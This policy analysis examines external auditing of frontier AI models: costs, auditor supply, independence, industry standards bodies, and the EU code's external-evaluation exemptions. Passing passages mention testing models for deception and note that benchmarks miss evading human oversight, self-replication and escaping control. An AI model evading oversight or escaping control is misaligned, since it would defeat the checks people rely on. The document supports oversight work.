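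The size of the burden is disputed. Representative Ann Wagner said in June 2025 that the requirement can cost a company more than $1 million a year (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). That is several times GAO's median of $219,000, which covers only the rise in auditors' fees. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 in fees and $400,000 in internal costs. Cunningham (2025) testified to Congress that the requirement is one of the costs that discourage companies from listing their shares.

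An exemption also has costs. Investors know less about a company whose controls nobody has checked, and they pay less for its shares. Studies that GAO reviewed found that newly listed companies eligible for lighter disclosure rules sold their shares at a larger discount than similar companies had before those rules existed. An AI startup without an outside test could have the same trouble selling to cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks.

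But a shared test also saves money for companies that build on somebody else's model. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter meant it to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, although about 33 models were above the compute threshold in July 2025. An AAL-1 audit of all 33 would cost about $15 million, which would be recovered if 1,500 companies each saved $10,000 on checks they no longer had to make.

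These savings don't help a startup that trains its own powerful model and has to pay $450,000, a negligible sum for its largest competitor. Testing costs therefore give incumbents an advantage over small rivals that train models, but not over small firms in general.

Exempting small firms from testing would remove their cost disadvantage but leave their capable models untested. Charging developers according to their size would avoid that. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They calculate that a top company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. If the scheme also covered small developers, one with $20 million of such spending would pay $10,000, and the fund would cover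 the rest of its $450,000 audit. A $10 million contribution would pay for 22 such audits. The large companies would be subsidising their competitors, which may be why nobody has set up the fund, but they could also expect fewer accidents that damage the whole industry.

### Making tests cheaper

Reusing results is the simplest way to save money. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because they publish only a final score without the detailed records others could use. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than every known technique for shortening tests. Soder and Prović suggest that countries also recognise one another's assessments, because a developer would pay $1.35 million instead of $450,000 if three countries each demanded their own AAL-1 audit. Sharing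 everything would be a mistake, however, since a developer could train its next model on published questions and answers.

Automation has already cut the time for some tests of AI agents from weeks to hours. Researchers have also cut the computing needed for tests with fixed sets of questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, they have cut computing by only a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for shortening tests in which the agent has to train a model itself. A shortened test that ranks models correctly may still miss a rare but dangerous failure, which is often what a safety tester is looking for. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs but add that auditors may have to spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

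Governments can also pay part of the bill. AISI has about £66 million a year in public funding, so taxpayers already cover much of the cost of its tests. A government could offer small developers free tests by a public institute like AISI, or a grant towards a private test. For a developer with a $20 million budget, a grant covering 80% of a $450,000 fee would cut the cost from 2.25% of its budget to 0.45%. Ten such grants a year would cost the government $3.6 million.

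Giving small firms more time costs the government nothing, and it helped under Sarbanes-Oxley, where some companies used the exemption to build up their controls before an auditor examined them. This approach suits AI less well because a new company's weak accounting mainly threatens its own investors, while a small developer's model can endanger everybody as soon as it is released.

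## Whether there are enough qualified and independent testers

A grant is little use to a developer that can't find a qualified tester. NetChoice made the lack of qualified auditors its main objection when it testified against the Illinois audit bill on 26 May 2026. It told legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established method for auditing the safety of frontier models, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked the state to drop the requirement, or at least to commission a study first and require audits only once the standards and auditors were in place. The bill became law that July, and the audits start in January 2028.

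### Standards, certificates and methods

NetChoice's claim about standards is too broad. A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a package offered jointly by the American accountants' institute AICPA and the start-up AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

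None of these standards tells an auditor how to judge whether a frontier model is safe to release. Another standard, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organisations), comes closer but covers the terms on which evaluators work, such as their independence and access. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites early adoption of AEF-1 by METR, SecureBio and the non-profit lab Transluce.

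The Illinois audit is less demanding than NetChoice suggests, because it concerns compliance. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run, without any agreed standard of safety. But NetChoice is right that some of the bill's terms give an auditor little to measure. NetChoice asks whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of catastrophe would count as an "unreasonable" risk, and the bill sets no threshold.

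The claim about certified auditors is correct, since no government yet licenses anyone to audit frontier models. But in July 2026 the EU's AI Office presented a plan to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would have to be experts in the risk they examine and free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The plan may still change. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered ways to improve the quality of the wider market for AI checks. The government has since formed a consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*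 (2026).

However, auditors can do this work without being certified. CAISI found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and METR found the misleading sentence in Anthropic's risk report, both without a certificate. Certification mainly helps buyers or regulators who can't judge the work directly.

NetChoice's case is strongest on testing methods. Three experts, two of them former chief AI officials at American agencies, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Among other problems, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls existing work on AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

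Partial methods exist. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member companies assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders confirming results or adding expertise at either stage. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype for examining how an organisation builds and runs a system. An assessor maps who is responsible at each stage, interviews those people, grades the process and its results against a rubric, and writes a report from a template. Two competent auditors could still use different methods on the same company and reach different conclusions.

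### How many testers there are

The AI Office's July workshop gives the best recent count of organisations able to evaluate frontier models. The office selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and experts from 19 attended. The count is rough because the office also considered applicants' contributions to the policy debate, some evaluators may not have applied, and an organisation that can test a model for biological risks may know little about cyber attacks.

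The market for AI assurance as a whole is much larger. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a British government report from November 2024, counted 524 firms in the UK selling AI assurance goods or services, with about 12,600 employees, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Most of this work does not involve frontier models, so a hiring-software company may have many firms to choose from while a frontier developer has only a few.

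Figures on how many people test frontier AI are incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while METR's team inside Anthropic has six members. But a rule limited to frontier developers may not require many testers. METR's autumn assessment took 28 person-weeks and covered one kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. If each kind took 28 person-weeks, one developer would need 112 person-weeks a year, or about two and a half full-time auditors, and fifteen developers would need about 37 auditors.

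Testing every release would require many more testers. If 15 developers each released 22 models a year, the rate used in the earlier example, there would be 330 models to test. Testing each for just one kind of risk, at 28 person-weeks per model, would take about 205 people working full-time. A workforce about the size of today's therefore looks large enough to audit leading developers yearly, but not to run a full outside test of every new model.

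These figures are based on the assumption that any qualified person can do any of the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, disagrees. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. He also wants auditors to have access to people, because auditors with a million documents can be as helpless as auditors with none. Smaller evaluators could cover more roles by forming consortia or subcontracting, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

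### No market without a mandate

Few people will train as AI auditors or set up auditing firms unless companies are going to buy audits. Few companies buy audits that no law requires, and legislators hesitate to require audits when so few people can carry them out. NetChoice's proposed study would not solve this problem, since the shortage of auditors it would probably find exists partly because no law requires audits.

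A law with a delayed start can create demand for auditors while giving them time to prepare. Illinois has given them about 18 months to hire staff and agree on methods, after which they are guaranteed customers. Voluntary promises can also create demand, such as the agreement by six companies to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. interface wants the EU and its member states to support new assessors with grants and competitions, and to build their own testing capacity.

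But the number of auditors may grow faster than the number of good ones, as criticism of the first Digital Services Act audits suggests. The American companies' promise could also lead to weak audits because, as Desai points out, the White House accord behind it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

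Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited firms would bring the company business. The accountancy body ACCA likewise urges policymakers to build up the market for AI assessments, some of which accountants would carry out. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, has the opposite interest. Anyone can check Desai's point against the text of the accord, but her preference for accreditation and established assurance professionals deserves more caution.

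### Medical devices: more work than the inspectors could do

In the EU, a requirement for outside checks on medical devices has already outgrown the supply of people to carry them out. The EU tightened its rules in 2017, partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. More devices now needed approval from a notified body (an organization designated to assess them), the checks became stricter, and every notified body had to apply for a new designation. The first received one in January 2019, about 20 months after the law entered into force. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 at the latest to replace them.

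When the European Commission proposed extending the deadline, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. About 22,800 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, roughly 17,000 of them in the final five months. The Commission warned that hospitals could run short of devices. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

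This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because medical devices already had experienced inspectors and decades of technical standards. It also shows how extending a missed deadline can reward delay, since manufacturers that paid early for the new certificate gained little over those that waited. The EU limited this problem by giving extra time only to manufacturers that had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September 2024.

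However, only about 33 AI models were above the EU's compute threshold in July 2025, compared with 22,800 expiring medical device certificates. Requiring outside tests of every high-risk use of AI would cover far more products, making the situation much more like that of medical devices.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

A developer can influence an outside auditor without asking for a favourable report, because it chooses the auditor, pays the fee, controls access to its models and decides whether to hire the auditor again. Koivula and Tlaie note that many assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to dependence on the companies they assess. If an auditor has five clients that pay equally, losing one over a harsh report cuts its revenue by a fifth, and the report may also put off the other four.

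Accounting researchers have studied this problem for decades, with mixed results. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This suggests that companies choose auditors to get more favourable reports, and that they succeed.

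Evidence on fees is less clear. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between consulting fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling company might fail. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighs the financial incentive. A new AI auditor has less reputation to lose, and courts have hardly begun to decide when it would be liable.

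The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

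Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Repeat measurements also work better for smoke than for frontier AI, where two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But the result suggests that how companies hire auditors can matter a great deal, even with the same auditors and instruments.

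### Remedies for dependence

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes much the same arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Its main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A company that expected a difficult audit could stay out and hire its own auditor, unless customers or the law required an assigned one. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would also separate paying for an assessment from choosing the assessor.

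Neither scheme removes the developer's control over access. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't repeat its work without the company's cooperation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 for not addressing this. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an evaluation firm with money from their father, who invested in the company. The sister then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating the company.

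The AI Evaluator Forum's letter partly answers these objections. It asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. A company would find it harder to punish one critic if others had seen the same evidence.

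Evaluators who work inside a company face a subtler pressure, because they get to know the people whose work they judge. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". American law addresses a similar risk in financial auditing by requiring the lead audit partner to rotate off a client after five years. AI evaluators could rotate too, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

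Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from judging a past or future employer. American law generally bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company for a year after a member of its audit team there leaves for one of the company's top finance jobs. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. This would make the shortage worse, because AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A narrower rule would bar former employees only from auditing their old company and its close partners. An engineer who left OpenAI last month could then audit Google, but she might still hold OpenAI shares, so the rule would also have to cover financial interests.

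The last remedy is a public body that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Research on the PCAOB is encouraging. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. An AI overseer would need experts, but it could reinspect a sample of audits with a fairly small staff.

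### Who could do the testing

Four kinds of organisation could carry out the tests, and each has a different weakness.

| Tester | Who pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors and non-profits | Developers or donors | Can grow with demand and specialise | Depend on clients or donors, and on access |
| Licensed verifiers (IVOs) | Usually developers | Can lose their licence for poor work | Government must be able to judge their work |
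| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Access to secret knowledge, and no clients to please | Limited staff, and exposure to politics |
| Industry standards body | Mostly AI companies | Money for experts and computing | Companies fund their own supervisor |

Licensed verifiers would be private auditors with a government permit, as in the FRONTIER bill now before Congress. A licence sets a minimum standard, but developers who can choose among licensed firms may still pick the most lenient one.

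Government institutes have the best record of the four on testing for dangerous capabilities, including AISI's cyber tests and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. Neither institute needs developers' fees, but politicians control their budgets and leadership. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have also weakened the independence of US federal agencies, so it wants private auditors under public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

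*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and to learn trade secrets, so their findings would need a neutral referee.

### The standards body that AI companies want

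On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a non-profit. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

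The proposed body would work as follows:

1. It sets benchmarks that define a frontier model, and updates them as the field advances.
2. Developers voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for risks such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the US.

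Models below the benchmarks, such as some from start-ups or universities, would be exempt, so the plan's final stage would make outside testing the default above a capability threshold. The plan also addresses the shortage of testers, because industry money could fund salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, and expects the body to eventually write secret tests that developers can't train for.

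The Council on Foreign Relations experts accept the FINRA model as a reasonable start but compare its funding to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings and the conflict of interest damaged public trust. To address this conflict, FINRA gives public members more seats than industry members, although critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time. The experts propose that neutral donors or governments fund the work of defining "safe" and that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They add that American allies may not accept an industry-funded American body as an international authority, which matters for a G7 code.

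The plan has since reportedly lost one of FINRA's main safeguards, government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies now plan to proceed without that oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing and for certifying outside auditors. If so, the companies would help choose who may audit them, without a public supervisor who could object to their choices.

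### What makes an assessment useful

A qualified, independent auditor can still produce a report that changes nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, has set out what else is necessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) wants assessors to be free to decide what they examine and how they describe what they find. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI governance lab, gave Rubio-Licht four further conditions:

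- standards for measuring risks
- channels for telling relevant outsiders when a model fails a safety check
- a duty to fix the faults that assessors find
- a clear division of responsibilities

The duty to fix faults matters because, as the earlier cost-benefit rule showed, a test is worth little if nobody acts on its findings.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns about scope, citing New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The law applies only when a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does, so missing reports don't prove that an employer broke the law. More auditors would not have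 helped, because employers could conclude that they didn't need one.

### Rules that allow for a shortage

A testing rule can cover a few models at first and expand as the supply of testers grows. Suppose 33 models a year need a full outside test, and testers can handle 12 in the first year, with capacity growing by half each year. The table compares a rule that covers all 33 models immediately with one that starts with the riskiest.

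| Year | Tests available | Models waiting at year's end if the rule covers all 33 at once | Models covered by a phased rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 27 | 42 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 | 33 |
| 5 | 60 | 8 | 33 |

Under the immediate rule, the queue lasts into the sixth year, even though testers can handle a full year's models by the fourth year. Both rules lead to the same 57 tests in the first three years, but the phased rule reserves them for the riskiest models, while under the immediate rule a dangerous model may wait behind a harmless one that applied earlier. The example assumes that testers keep hiring, and they will only do so if they trust the timetable. Legislators should therefore set the later stages at the outset, because a promise to review the matter in three years wouldn't give anyone a reason to open a testing firm.

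Somebody still has to rank the models by risk before testing begins. Compute, short automated tests and results from earlier models can give a rough order. A ranking mistake does less harm under a phased rule than under a permanent exemption, because testers reach the remaining models within a few years.

A rule can also exempt a developer when no tester is available, but the developer might search half-heartedly, offer too low a fee or reject every candidate. The medical device extension suggests giving extra time only to companies that have already applied. An AI rule could require a developer to approach every accredited tester on a public list, offer the usual fee and keep the replies. The exemption would lapse when a tester became available, and the developer would then have to arrange the test even if the model was already on sale. For the riskiest models, a government institute could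 do a shorter test in the meantime, or the developer could limit the release to a small group of customers until the full test was complete.

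## How the EU code makes external testing the default

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest working example of external testing as a default with exemptions. Signatories must have outsiders evaluate every general-purpose model with systemic risk unless they can show that one of two exceptions applies. One exception covers developers that can't find a tester, provided they meet certain conditions.

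### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act requires all providers of such models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. The code describes one way to do this, but providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

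Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance but doesn't prove it. Brundage and colleagues write that signatories gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states in its objectives that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises GPAI providers, can therefore still find fault with a signatory that has followed every step. If a signatory skips a step, it breaks its commitment, but the AI Office can fine it only for breaching the Act.

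### The procedure step by step

The rules on external evaluation are in Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, which is available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider applies them separately to each systemic risk. Every provider must examine at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, the procedure runs as follows:

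1. The provider's own staff evaluate the model. External evaluation comes on top of this work and doesn't replace it.
2. The provider checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If it is, the provider may skip the external evaluation.
3. Otherwise, the provider starts looking early for qualified independent evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.
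4. The evaluators test the model. If the search has failed, the provider may go ahead without them, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.
5. The provider decides whether to release the model. It sends the AI Office a report that includes any available reports from the evaluators or explains why there were none.

The evaluators cannot veto the provider's decision, and the provider only has to tell the AI Office whether and how their input affected it. The provider can also send most of its report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must cover the evaluators' influence on the decision, but it need not justify an exemption from external testing. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learned why no outsider had tested it.

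A provider must repeat the assessment when a model changes materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. With a few exceptions, it must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, though it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. These rules make it harder to have one version tested and sell another, but the provider still judges which changes are material.

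### When a model counts as similar

A model qualifies for the similarity exemption only if it passes three tests:

- **Scenarios:** the provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- **Scores:** the model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
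- **Other differences:** the provider knows of no change in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The reference model must also meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the provider must know the model well. The code assumes this for the provider's own models, but for somebody else's model, the provider needs all the information it would use to assess that model, including the weights. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

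An older reference model may never have had an external test. This matters less than it did in 2025, because today's leading models are far more capable and would fail the score comparison. But a provider could still use an old model to exempt a new, weaker one.

The comparison is useful only if the benchmarks measure the relevant risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies they measure. It found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Two models could therefore have identical scores on those benchmarks but differ greatly in their risk of escaping human control. A provider would need more specialised tests to compare them on that risk.

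The code is also unclear about whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next release. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. Read strictly, this rules out exempt models, because they skipped the external part, but it could also mean only that a model completed everything the code required of it. If exempt models qualify, small increases in risk could again add up without any outside test. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting only reference models that outsiders have tested.

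### Who may test, and on what terms

An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The code doesn't specify how large a fee creates financial dependence, so it's unclear whether an evaluator that earns half its income from one provider would qualify.

To be qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. If they need confidential material, they must agree to protect it. Most of these terms require judgement to apply, which is why the AI Office's plan to score evaluators matters.

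Under the code, evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, they can look at a model's internal activity and chain of thought, or use a version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. The provider may not store or analyse the test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

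The code doesn't explain what "appropriate" access means in practice, which leaves much to negotiation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes this gap and proposes a set of access levels to fill it. It argues that more access would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability or overestimating one, but acknowledges that providing the access could strain a company's staff.

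After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought if there is one, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The similarity exemption applies too, but a provider that fails to find evaluators before release must still give access afterwards.

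### Three releases

Suppose a provider already sells a model that has completed the full assessment and can serve as a reference. The model scores 70 out of 100 on a general ability benchmark and 40 on a hacking benchmark (all numbers in this example are invented). The provider now plans three releases and checks each for the risk of cyber attacks.

| | Major new model | Minor update | Smaller version |
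|---|---|---|---|
| General score (reference: 70) | 82 | 70 | 58 |
| Hacking score (reference: 40) | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| New way to cause harm | Yes, attacks on well-defended networks | No | No, if sold through the same API |
| Other change that raises the risk | Yes, it works alone for days | No, only its tone changes | No |
| External evaluation | Required | Exempt | Exempt |

The major new model fails all three tests. It would need outside evaluators even if its hacking score had stayed at 40, because the general score counts too. A large jump in general ability therefore rules out the exemption for all four risks. If the public call takes 20 business days and the evaluation another 20, the provider has to start at least eight weeks before release. A provider with evaluators already under contract could start four weeks later.

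Now suppose that nobody qualified answers the call. The provider's limit is a 1% yearly chance that the model contributes to a major attack. It estimates a 0.6% chance from its own tests and normally adds a safety margin of 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 0.8%. If it widens the margin to 0.5 points because no outsider has checked the result, the total is 1.1%, and it must add safeguards or wait. If it widens the margin to only 0.3 points, the total is 0.9%, and it can release the model. The code doesn't fix the size of the adjustment, so a failed search for an evaluator can delay the release or have no effect on it.

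The minor update is exempt, but a small change could end the exemption. If the provider also loosened a filter on hacking requests, the update could fail the third test even with the same scores. Letting the model operate a user's computer might create a new way to cause harm.

The smaller version could need an outside evaluation that the update does not, even though it is weaker on both benchmarks. If the provider published the smaller model's weights, attackers could remove the safeguards on their own machines, which customers of the original model can't do. That could be a materially different scenario, in which case the evaluation would be required.

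Three months later, researchers find a reliable way around the original model's safeguards, so that model no longer counts as a safe reference. The provider then has six months to find another reference model for the two exempt releases or carry out all the steps it skipped. That is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. The provider may keep selling both releases in the meantime, unless it finds their own risks unacceptable.

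In all three cases the provider runs the comparison itself, so self-classification is still a problem. But the provider has to justify the result to a regulator that can ask for the evidence, which the G7's Hiroshima code doesn't require.

### From the first draft to the final text

Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote three drafts before the final text. The first, of 14 November 2024, already provided for a safety report on each model, which had to match what the company used for its own decisions. Critics objected that this could lead legal departments to restrict staff research on risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 19 December 2024, dropped the matching requirement. Instead, the report had to give the provider's reasoning, include any reports by outsiders who had reviewed the model before release, and describe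 whether and how their assessments had informed the decision to sell it.

The second draft also contained a weaker form of the similarity rule. A provider could argue for a less detailed report if its model was well behind the leading models and very similar to others on the market. In the final text, similarity to a reference model can remove the need for external evaluation.

By the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the code required external assessment both before and after release, as is clear from the objections in Microsoft's paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper also opposed the draft's emphasis on access to the inside of models and its detailed qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a PhD.

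The final text kept the requirement, with changes that met some of these objections:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 16 | 10 |
| Place of external evaluation | Measures of its own | An appendix, and a measure on monitoring after release |
| Model used for comparison | "Safe originator model" | "Safe reference model" |
| Access inside the model | Emphasised | "As appropriate", with security measures |
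| A PhD for evaluation teams | Among the proposed qualifications | One of three examples, alongside practical experience |

Two of Microsoft's three conditions for external assessment, additional risk and the availability of assessors, have counterparts in the final text. But the burden of proof is reversed, so the provider must arrange an evaluation unless it shows that the model is similar or that its search for evaluators failed. Microsoft's other condition, that the provider lack expertise, has no counterpart, so even an expert provider needs outside evaluators unless one of those exceptions applies. The text's example of a 20-day public call matches the four-week search that interface had asked for.

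The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) treats this default as consistent with proportionality, which the AI Act requires of the code. One of the draft's principles is that measures should be stricter for higher levels of risk "or uncertain risks of severe harm". On this view, not knowing how dangerous a powerful model is counts as a reason to test it.

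### Does the AI Act leave the choice to the provider?

The main legal objection concerns recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions internal or external testing "as appropriate". In its paper, Microsoft reads this as letting the provider choose. If that is right, a code meant to help providers comply with the Act shouldn't take the choice away.

One good reply is that a recital helps to interpret the law but doesn't create rights of its own, and the Act's binding articles require evaluation without saying who must carry it out. Another is that "as appropriate" need not mean "as the provider prefers". Internal testing may be appropriate for a minor update but inadequate for a model with new abilities. The code makes roughly this distinction, since it allows internal testing alone for similar models.

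Providers can also decline to sign the code, which weakens the complaint that it imposes a new duty. But Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects them either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If the AI Office measures everyone against the code, a company that relies on internal tests alone will have to show that they are as good as external ones.

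The legal objection would be strong against a binding rule that always required external testing, but it is weaker against this code, which is voluntary and has two exemptions. If the AI Office ever penalises a provider for not using external testers, a court may have to decide whether the objection holds.

### Practice under the code

Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed Meta and Chinese AI companies as notable non-signatories.

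Even so, the public can learn little about how signatories use the exemptions. The full reports go to the AI Office. Providers must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The summaries must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but they don't have to name the external evaluators. Providers don't have to publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe. The releases that skip external testing are therefore the hardest for the public to identify, and there seems to be no public count of them.

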